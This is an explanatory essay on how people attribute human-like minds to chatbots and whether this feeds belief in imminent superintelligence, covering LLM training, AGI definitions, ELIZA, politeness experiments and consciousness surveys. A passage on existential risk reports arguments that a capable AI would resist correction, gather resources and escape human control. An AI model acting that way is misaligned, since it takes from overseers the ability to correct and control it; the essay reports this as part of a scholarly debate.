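# Attributing human-like intelligence to chatbots, and the claim that it feeds a myth of imminent all-powerful AI

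## The claim and its premises

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human-like mental states, traits or motives to something that is not human. People do it with pets, clouds and cars. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, many have also done it with chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some critics think this habit has political consequences. They argue that when a program seems to understand its users, it is easier to believe that an all-powerful machine intelligence is on the way, and that this belief distracts people from the harm AI systems already cause.

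Junyi Ji argues in *Demystify ChatGPT* that people now describe AI with words normally used for humans, such as "intelligence", "feelings" and "hallucinating". Readers who do not know how differently the software works then build a "technological myth" from these words. In Ji's account, the myth exaggerates what AI can do and makes it look threatening, and the alarm hides present problems, including the exploitation of workers who label content for AI companies. Ji supports this with a count of tweets and an argument that chatbots lack human creativity. The paper appeared in January 2024 in *AI in Education, Culture, Finance, and War*, an issue of the Stanford journal GRACE. GRACE's *About the Journal* describes the journal as student-run and peer-reviewed, so the paper is better taken as a clear statement of the argument than as an authority for it.

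Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes a more ambitious case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. He thinks the fear that AI will exterminate humanity rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines will have goals, desires and an urge to survive, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. He had already set out the three in a white paper, which his own institute, the Internet Governance Project, summarised in *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024). The abstract of the 2025 article, which Neuroscience News reprints in *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, ends with his argument that the myth diverts attention from the problems of AI applications in human hands and encourages "sweeping and potentially authoritarian policy interventions".

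Ji and Mueller overlap less than it first appears. Ji worries about ordinary users who credit ChatGPT with understanding, while Mueller is mostly after computer scientists and policymakers who credit a future machine with motives. Still, the two cases fit together into one argument with five premises:

1. People attribute human-like understanding to chatbots.
2. The attribution is unwarranted.
3. The attribution makes an all-powerful AI seem near.
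4. No such AI is near.
5. The belief that it is near diverts attention from present harms.

The conclusion is that debate and regulation should turn from superintelligence to the systems now in use. Mueller would leave medical AI to medical regulators and data scraping to copyright law.

Mueller's abstract defines anthropomorphism as an "unwarranted attribution", which makes the second premise true by definition. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in their research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the word for treating a system as if it had human-like capacities, whether or not it has them. Their usage is better here because it leaves that question to be answered by examining the systems.

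### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A three-hundred-word reply takes several hundred rounds.

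The probabilities come from a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers set those strengths. In the first stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the errors. Patterns that help with the prediction form inside the network during training, without anyone typing in rules of grammar or facts about geography. *RLP* (2025), a paper on training methods, notes that the network learns patterns of syntax, meaning and usage that carry over to other tasks.

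After pre-training alone, a language model continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on human feedback. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this process. People rank outputs, and developers use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model. The language model then produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. This procedure selects for answers that people like, which directly affects the impression a chatbot makes.

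When an answer can be checked, as with a sum or a program that has tests, developers base the reward on whether it is correct instead of on human taste. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) treats this as a separate branch of training, suited to fields such as mathematics where software can verify the solution. This training has helped to produce "reasoning" systems, which generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits high until it is ground and dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model generated text comparing pencils, coffee beans and candles with the clues, then answered that it was a coffee bean.

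The last part is the software around the model. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Developers can connect a model to a browser, a memory store or a computer's controls, and have its output trigger actions. These tools turn the program into an agent, which can search the web, write software or buy things online with little supervision.

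Critics often say that a chatbot "only predicts the next word". This correctly describes how the output appears, one token after another, but it leaves out a good deal about the training. The reward stages shift the model's probabilities towards whatever earned reward, including correct proofs and working code, so they no longer estimate what some web page would have said next. This does not show that a model understands anything, but it makes the phrase a poor guide to what such a system can do, which is what the forecast about superintelligence depends on.

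The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar human term in a narrow technical sense, so that the audience hears the familiar meaning and the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. One of their examples is "chain of thought". The researchers who popularised this method left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in their paper's title. Glosslighting, as LaCroix et al. define it, does not require an intent to deceive; it is enough that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it. They argue that such language drives cycles of hype and helps to raise investment.

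The third premise is that attribution turns into inflated expectation, and this is the most developed account of how that could happen. However, it is a philosophical analysis, and the premise is a causal claim about what people come to believe. Freire and colleagues think human-like framing may make speculative machine minds vivid, but they add that its specific causal role still needs empirical study.

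### AGI, superintelligence, existential risk and myth

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, but there is no agreed definition. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds the definitions "all over the map", including human-level intelligence, competence at economically useful thinking, and a new superintelligent form of life. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this description ignores physical skills such as walking, and that human cognition is not general.

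Hendrycks and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. The systems of 2025 did not meet this standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, explains that the standard requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, while these systems did very well where knowledge counts but badly at some basic functions, above all storing new long-term memories. It also finds that this kind of AGI need not act on its own initiative.

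Superintelligence is a stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain. This definition does not include unlimited power over the physical world. That is a further assumption, the omnipotence assumption, which Mueller attacks separately. Yet the Georgia Tech press text in Neuroscience News describes AGI as a superintelligence that is "all-powerful and fully autonomous", treating three separate ideas as one.

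The claim that no such AI is near is easy to defend if it refers to an omnipotent machine, but if it refers to a system that matches an educated adult on a battery of tests, it depends on scores that change with every new model. Critics often cite a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* bases its headline partly on that figure. But the respondents were judging whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive, and they answered in early 2025. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from further training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. The survey therefore can no longer support the premise that no such AI is near.

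Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to limit the term to extinction, since most of the debate about AI concerns that. They distinguish two routes to it. In the first, which usually assumes AGI or superintelligence, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and escapes control. In the second, people cause the catastrophe by accident or on purpose, for instance with a pathogen that AI helped them design. This route doesn't require superintelligence, so proving that superintelligence is a fantasy would address only the first.

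"Myth" has two senses, and the argument can switch between them. In everyday use a myth is a false belief, which is what Mueller means when he calls AGI "an unscientific myth". Scholars of technology also use the word for a widely shared story about what a technology is and will become, which shapes conduct whether or not it is true. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with a promise that AGI is "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence will follow. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes such promises as central to the companies' pitch to investors. That is good evidence of a myth in the scholars' sense, but no evidence that the promises are false. The expectation of a Moon landing organised budgets and careers in the 1960s, and it proved correct.

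### Why the premises stand or fall separately

A chess program can beat any human player, yet hardly anyone thinks it understands the game as a person does. The same could be true of much broader systems. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so if developers can keep raising performance in research, programming and planning, it could arrive without any real understanding. Freire and colleagues insist that human-like performance need not come with a human-like mind. Critics use that point to play down chatbots, but it also means that a system without a mind could still be highly capable. Conversely, chatbots might understand a fair amount, and progress might still stall for lack of chips, data or ideas.

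Showing that people hold a belief for a bad reason does not refute it. Even if millions of users expect superintelligence only because ChatGPT sounds like a person, the expectation could still be correct, and other people hold it for other reasons. The case for danger that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want from an AI. Its other premises are that staying in operation and gathering resources would help with almost any goal, and that AI might improve itself rapidly. The conclusion is that such a system would resist correction, and that a superintelligent one would probably succeed. This case does not mention how chatbots sound. Mueller replies that it tacitly attributes human motives to AI, which is a serious objection, but he would have to show that it holds against this reasoning rather than against the impressions of ChatGPT users.

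The diversion claim is independent too. Swoboda and colleagues set out what they call the Distraction Argument, in which talk of existential risk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame discussion around the future, and steers legislators towards AI that does not exist yet. If it has those effects, the argument runs, it distracts from present harm. No premise says that the risk is unreal. A hospital that prepares for a real epidemic can neglect its other patients, and a groundless rumour of an epidemic may take nothing from anyone. (Swoboda and his co-authors find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.)

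The forecast does affect how much is lost when attention shifts from present harms to superintelligence. That attention is mostly wasted if no superintelligence is near. But if one may be near, the attention has some value as preparation, and a critic then needs a sixth premise, that neglecting present harms does more harm than the preparation does good.

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others, and people in this dispute combine them differently. Critics of the industry such as Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru hold that the story of all-powerful AI serves the companies whose products do harm now. Mueller, like some others, thinks AGI is a confused idea and wants each use of AI governed by the rules of its own sector. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Bostrom warn that AI more capable than people could escape human control, and that safeguards have to come first.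 Many company leaders promise AGI soon and present it chiefly as a benefit, although Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed much of the speculation and said that current problems deserved full attention. Some researchers, including Swoboda and his colleagues, deny that concern for present harms has to compete with concern for future ones.

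## Why fluent conversation gives the impression of a mind

Psychologists studied why people see minds in unlikely places long before chatbots existed. Their theories bear on the first premise of the critics' argument, that people attribute human-like understanding to chatbots. The theories differ on whether such an attribution is a belief, a quick impression that someone has without believing it, or just a convenient way of speaking. The difference matters for the later premises. Someone who believes that ChatGPT understands might well come to expect a machine that outthinks everyone, but it is hard to see why a convenient way of speaking would lead to that expectation.

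### Moving shapes and false alarms

In the classic experiment, which involved no conversation, Heider and Simmel (1944, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the film-makers moved slightly between exposures.

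In the first of three experiments, 34 undergraduate women had to write down what happened in the film. Thirty-three described it as the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and nineteen told a connected story. In a typical story, a man expects to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The other woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though near the end she called the large triangle "he".

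Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Their answers agreed closely, and 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or similar. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more, and one student saw Man struggling against Fate. Heider and Simmel tentatively inferred that particular features of the motion prompt particular interpretations, so that a sudden impact, for example, looks like a blow.

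However, the film did have a plot. Heider and Simmel's own list of scenes includes a fight that the large triangle wins, so the students who watched it forwards were partly recovering a story that the film-makers had put there. Their written descriptions also don't establish what they believed, and presumably none of them thought that cardboard could be angry. Heider and Simmel used a few anthropomorphic words themselves, because a purely geometrical account "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand". The experiment is strong evidence that very slight cues lead people to describe things as if they had minds, but it doesn't show that people believe those descriptions.

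One explanation for this readiness is evolutionary. According to Freire and colleagues, Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, proposed that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a tendency to detect agents where there are none. Following Stewart Guthrie, he argued that this tendency could be beneficial overall, because someone who mistakes the wind in a bush for a predator wastes a little effort, while someone who mistakes a predator for the wind may die.

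Let *p* be the probability that the rustle is a predator, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Fleeing is the better choice on average when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. An animal could then run from nearly a hundred harmless rustles for every real predator and still be making the better choice on average.

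Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, accepts this reasoning but considers it incomplete. It explains why the impression of an agent comes so fast, but not why it persists when a person knows better. A walker who sees that the noise was only the wind calms down, whereas many chatbot users go on feeling that someone is listening. The reasoning also doesn't explain why people go from noticing that something is there to crediting it with sympathy or a grasp of algebra. Lisdorf's later version of the theory extends it from agents to intentions, which explains only part of that step. It is also hard to test what ancestral conditions selected for. The evolutionary argument seems plausible as background, but it doesn't explain much about chatbots in particular.

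### Why people do it more in some cases than in others

People do not anthropomorphize everything equally. They may plead with a car that will not start and never say a word to a spoon. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain this variation in *On seeing human* (2007), which has become the standard psychological theory of anthropomorphism. They named three factors:

- **Knowledge of humans.** People know what it is like to be human better than they know anything else, so they use this knowledge as a model for unfamiliar things, especially when something brings it to mind.
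- **The wish to understand and predict.** Treating a thing as if it had intentions gives people a way to explain what it does. Psychologists call this "effectance motivation", and *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by Waytz, traces the term to a paper of 1959.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact may look for it elsewhere.

Chatbots fit the first factor well, since they use ordinary language and take turns in conversation. They also seem to fit the second. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism, and chatbots are hard to predict because the same question can produce different answers.

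The evidence on the third factor is mixed. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), Epley, Akalis and colleagues reported three studies in which lonely people, including some whom the experimenters had made to feel lonely, saw more human-like qualities in things such as gadgets and pets, or believed more strongly in supernatural agents. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the correlational part with a large sample in a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before the results were known. Peer Community In, the organisation that reviewed it, describes the outcome as a non-replication. Measurement was part of the problem, because different scales meant to measure anthropomorphism correlated only weakly with one another and many answers were at the bottom of the scale.

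However, the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes an experiment with considerably more participants than the original. They read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings, and the lonelier participants ascribed more human traits to them. The evidence does not yet settle whether loneliness makes people see minds in machines. Chatbots can answer back, unlike an alarm clock, so they might attract lonely people even if gadgets do not. The replication by Xiao and colleagues did support another part of the theory, that people find a gadget more human-like the less controllable they think it is.

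### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that describing a system in mental terms need not be a mistake, because it can help people predict what the system will do. He called this strategy the intentional stance. People treat the system as if it had beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do it. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's next move by working through its circuits or code, but it is far quicker to suppose that the program "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat.

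Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as purely practical, so taking it assumes nothing about what the system is really like. Dennett went further, holding that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from this stance. On his view, whether a system has "real" beliefs matters much less than most people think. But people can use the strategy without accepting his philosophy, and most who say their satnav "thinks" they are on another road have surely never considered it.

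Treating a chatbot as if it had thoughts is often the only practical way to make sense of what it does. A user who asks about trains to Cambridge and receives times for the wrong country may conclude that the chatbot "thought" they meant Massachusetts, and will then know how to reword the question. Nobody could work that out by calculating token probabilities. This makes it hard to measure anthropomorphism from how people talk, because the same sentence can express a sincere belief or a convenient shortcut.

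The stance can be tested by checking whether its predictions come true. Someone who treats a program as understanding English should expect it to reply sensibly to unexpected remarks. The first famous chatbot quickly failed this test, and its users' reactions are still the usual starting point for discussions of anthropomorphism in AI.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Users typed on an electric typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed its replies on the same typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains the method by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem sympathetic, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The foreigner can form the same kind of question from whatever words follow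 "I am".

ELIZA applied the same trick by rule. Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", it could proceed as follows:

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns attached to that keyword until one fits. Here the pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words.
3. The pattern cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
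4. A matching template, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), gives the form of the reply. The program puts the third part in place of the 3 and types "What makes you think I hate you".

The meaning of "hate" plays no part in this. The rule would handle "outrank", or a nonsense word, in exactly the same way.

A few refinements made the replies more convincing. Some keywords outranked others, so in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" took precedence over "I", and the program could ask who in particular the user had in mind. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program used a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes returned to an earlier sentence containing "my". It also rotated its templates to avoid repeating itself. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried by then held about fifty entries.

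The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who kept patients talking by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose, and so supplies both that purpose and any insight the therapist seems to have. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, adds that in the sample conversation he had published, every reply except the last responded only to the sentence just before it, so any continuity a reader noticed in those replies was illusory.

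Weizenbaum's accounts of how users reacted are vivid but contain little evidence. In *ELIZA*, he mentions that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human, but he doesn't say how many or describe a procedure. The most famous story is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024), he drew the much stronger conclusion that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

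The secretary's request does not support so strong a conclusion. She may not have wanted her boss to read what she was typing, just as she might not have wanted him to read her diary. Weizenbaum's other users, according to his 1967 paper, had been told to imagine a personal problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of that role. The replies got worse very quickly if they did. People who follow these instructions will behave as if someone understands them, whether or not they believe it.

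Berry and Ciston, who work on a project to reconstruct ELIZA's history, found several versions of its sample conversation in the archives. In one from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, while in the published version it is her mother. The published conversation is therefore not a plain transcript, and they think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation. ELIZA still shows that about fifty keywords can sustain an exchange that people find meaningful, if they supply most of the interpretation themselves. It does not show how many of them believed that the program understood.

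Later writers called this kind of over-reading the ELIZA effect. In a 1995 definition that Berry and Ciston quote, Douglas Hofstadter described it as a tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into symbols that computers string together.

The reactions most relevant to the argument about superintelligence may have come from onlookers. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on the 1976 book, lists three reactions that shocked Weizenbaum: people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed the program had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. The last is a small example of what the critics describe, in which people form an inflated view of a whole technology from their impression of a conversation. But it is an anecdote, and the technology's reputation at the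 time had other sources.

### Politeness and human-like cues

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began running experiments on such reactions. They argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers have minds. In a well-known study published in 1999, a computer tutored people and then asked them to rate its performance. People who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings than those who answered on a different computer or on paper, much as people might rate a teacher more kindly to the teacher's face. When asked, participants denied that they would be polite to a machine.

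Some later studies did not reproduce this result. Goldstein and colleagues found no such politeness towards handheld computers in 2002. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment with desktop computers in 2023 and did not find it either. She suggested that people may treat a technology socially while it is new to them and stop once they are used to it. If she is right, some of today's reactions to chatbots will fade, although a chatbot gives people much more to react to than a desktop tutoring program did.

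The theory is still useful for separating social reflexes from actual anthropomorphism. A person who types "thank you" to ChatGPT may be acting out of habit, without assuming anything about who is on the other end. Macrine therefore sets such habits aside and focuses on deeper reactions, such as feeling reassured when a chatbot "listens" or chastened when it disagrees.

Animism means attributing life, a soul or a spirit to things, but not necessarily a human kind of mind. Someone can regard a river as alive and sacred without supposing that it has human worries. The two kinds of attribution are related, however. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues, who showed people interactions between humans and robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, stronger animistic beliefs went with attributing more thought to the robots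 but not more emotion. Among Western participants, they went with attributing more emotion but not more thought. Much of the older research relied on American students, and it would be a mistake to assume that their reactions are universal.

A company can give a chatbot human-like features, such as a name, a voice and a cheerful manner, but users may or may not respond by attributing a mind to it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 types of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's output, from expressions of empathy to claims about the system's own abilities. The researchers examined 2,000 replies from a public collection of conversations, half of them selected because they contained words such as "I" and "you", along with replies to 100 prompts they wrote to elicit human-like behaviour.

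By their own account, this was a generous reading. They counted "I see" as a reference to having a body, and a reply that began by denying that the system had a personal name as a display of awareness. The list therefore shows what kinds of cue exist, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet them. It also shows how hard the cues are to avoid in English, since even a disclaimer usually begins with "I".

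Experiments that vary the cues have found mostly modest effects. In a 2018 study by Theo Araujo, people found a customer-service chatbot more human-like when it had a human name and an informal style than when it had a machine-like name and style. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues reported a larger experiment with 2,165 people in the United States. They varied whether a simulated language model answered in text alone or with speech as well, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". Adding speech made people anthropomorphize the system more and rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk in only one of the contexts they tested.

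The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which pooled experiments on human-like cues in text-based chatbots. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found a small positive effect on users' social responses, which varied with the type of cue, the task and how structured the conversation was. The review also cites studies in which human-like cues backfired by making the system uncanny, making angry customers angrier or frustrating experienced users.

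Critics of human-like design sometimes read too much into these experiments. Klein's "social responses" include trust, rapport and attitudes, and a person can find a chatbot pleasant without thinking that it has a mind. But chatbots may still make a strong impression overall, even if adding a name or pronoun has only a small effect. Both versions in such an experiment can hold a conversation, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the conversation itself, which may account for most of the impression a modern language model makes.

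### What language models changed

Until recently, only people could produce open-ended and relevant speech. A parrot could repeat a phrase and a recording could play one back, but neither could answer an unexpected question. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes treated this ability as a test. Freire and colleagues explain that he accepted that a machine might produce particular words in response to particular prompts, but denied that it could arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations people can respond to. Alan Turing later proposed a game in which an interrogator, communicating by text, tries to tell a computer from a human being. Both men treated conversation as evidence of thought, although Turing did not claim that passing as human would prove that a machine could think.

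Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that ordinary people rely on a similar rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. This rule worked well as long as only beings with minds could produce such language. People may also start using it very early in life. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, points to studies in which infants who could not yet speak often took the ability to communicate as a better sign of agency than physical resemblance to familiar agents.

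Macrine argues that language models are the first things to keep up a relevant, two-way conversation at a human pace without a living body behind them. Puppets, masks, novels and recorded voices also separate the signs of a person from the person to some extent, but someone moves the puppet, wrote the novel and spoke on the recording. She concludes that a way of recognising minds that worked for the whole of human evolution has become unreliable within a few years.

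Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this impression of a mind. Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful pattern, usually a face, in something like a cloud or an electrical socket. In the linguistic version, text that is coherent and responsive, expresses feeling or refers to itself gives people the impression of a subject that understands and has experiences. They intend the term for cases where the impression is stronger than the evidence for a mind, and add that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be right.

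Comparing a chatbot's apparent mind to a face seen in a cloud is helpful but imperfect. A cloud looks like a face by accident, whereas a chatbot's sentences resemble human ones because of its training. That training might also have produced some of the abilities behind human language, so the comparison is not enough reason to rule them out.

Freire and colleagues cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who observe that the sense of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models. In Dennett's terms, the intentional stance keeps working with the models. Freire and colleagues object that accuracy can decline over a long exchange, and that better performance might just strengthen the ELIZA effect. The second objection is partly fair, but it would be odd to give performance no weight, since people credit one another with understanding in large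 part because of reliable and relevant answers.

Everyday grammar may add a little to the impression. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" treats the program as a speaker. Freire and colleagues say this might strengthen anthropomorphism without causing it.

### Does knowing how it works remove the impression?

In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that". A year later he described his secretary, who knew perfectly well what ELIZA was but still responded to it as if to a person. The two accounts are compatible if the first concerns what people believe about a program and the second concerns their immediate reaction to it. An explanation can change the belief without changing the reaction, just as two lines in an optical illusion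 can go on looking unequal after someone has measured them and found them the same length.

From this idea, Macrine predicts that people will react more strongly the more fully a system reproduces the signals of a living speaker, regardless of what they believe about it. A good test would give some people a more fluent system than others and explain the mechanism to half of each group. If she is right, fluency will affect how strongly people feel that someone is there, but the explanation will not. This is still a hypothesis, and the existing evidence is mixed. Heyselaar's failed replication suggests that social reactions can wear off with experience. But survey research that Freire and colleagues cite found that people who used language models more often were more willing to attribute consciousness to them, though people who feel a presence may use chatbots more as a result.

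Even people with technical knowledge can sincerely believe that a machine has a mind. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, tested the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory speech by chatting with it. Reinecke recounts that the more Lemoine chatted with LaMDA, the more convinced he became that it was sentient. Google rejected his claim. This single case cannot show how common such beliefs are among engineers.

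Part of the reason may be that explaining how a language model works accounts for less of its behavior than explaining ELIZA did. Anyone who reads ELIZA's rules can trace a reply to the keyword and template that produced it. Knowing that a language model predicts tokens does not let anyone trace a particular answer, because the billions of adjusted connections that produced it remain largely opaque, even to specialists. Weizenbaum's observer could no longer think "I could have written that", and a user can fully accept the explanation and still wonder whether the model understands.

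Macrine concludes that designers should change the interface instead of relying on user education, and Reinecke puts much of the responsibility on developers, who decide, among other things, whether a chatbot uses the word "I". The experiments by Cohn and colleagues give little reason to expect that removing "I" alone would have much effect. If the impression of a mind comes mostly from fluent and relevant conversation, reducing that impression substantially would mean making chatbots worse at conversation, which their developers don't want to do.

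## What people attribute to chatbots

Surveys about the minds of chatbots have produced figures from 10% to 74%, mostly because researchers word the question differently and count different answers. The results are more consistent in showing that people credit ChatGPT with a good deal of intelligence and very little feeling. This matters for the critics' argument because forecasts of superintelligence are about machines' abilities rather than their feelings.

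### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

The best-known figure comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), which surveyed 300 US adults in July 2023. Participants rated whether ChatGPT had phenomenal consciousness, meaning experiences such as feelings and sensations, from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes), and 67% chose a number above 1. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a study of 1,736 people in Poland, used the same range and found that 74% chose a number above 1. Older and more educated Poles were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning Poles were slightly less sceptical.

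In the American study, someone who chooses 3 out of 100 counts towards the 67%, but presumably thinks that ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious. The ratings therefore don't support Colombatto's statement, in the University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Nor do they support the similar claim in the title of Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The study's abstract is worded more carefully, and mentions only "some possibility" of consciousness.

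In a later survey, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults the same question in July and August 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1, but half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or less. The average was 21.5, so a minority must have given much higher ratings. The ratings are also ambiguous. One person might use 20 to mean a 20% chance that ChatGPT is conscious, and another to mean that ChatGPT definitely has a faint kind of consciousness.

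The Sentience Institute has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. Sentience usually means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 18.8% of US adults said in 2023 that some existing robot or AI was sentient, 42.2% said that none was, and 39.0% were not sure. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that only 10% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought ChatGPT was sentient.

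Most of the gap between "two-thirds" and "one in five" comes from people who are unsure. Colombatto and Fleming's method counts them as attributing some consciousness, because an unsure person will not choose the bottom of the scale, while the AIMS figure leaves them out. Adding the "not sure" answers to the "yes" answers in AIMS gives 57.8%, close to the 57% that Colombatto and her colleagues found in 2024. One survey asks about ChatGPT and the other about any robot or AI, but the public's views appear similar in both.

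A third method is to ask for a probability. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, which they defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were much higher, 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large probabilities. A member of the public who answers 5% would probably count as attributing some consciousness on Colombatto and Fleming's scale, and would have to choose between "no" and "not sure" in AIMS.

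Differences between samples seem to matter less than the wording, and they would work in the other direction. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the same questions in the AIMS wave of November and December 2024 from a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults and from 1,510 adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In the representative sample, 17% said that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% on Prolific. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming also recruited through Prolific, which probably did not inflate their figure.

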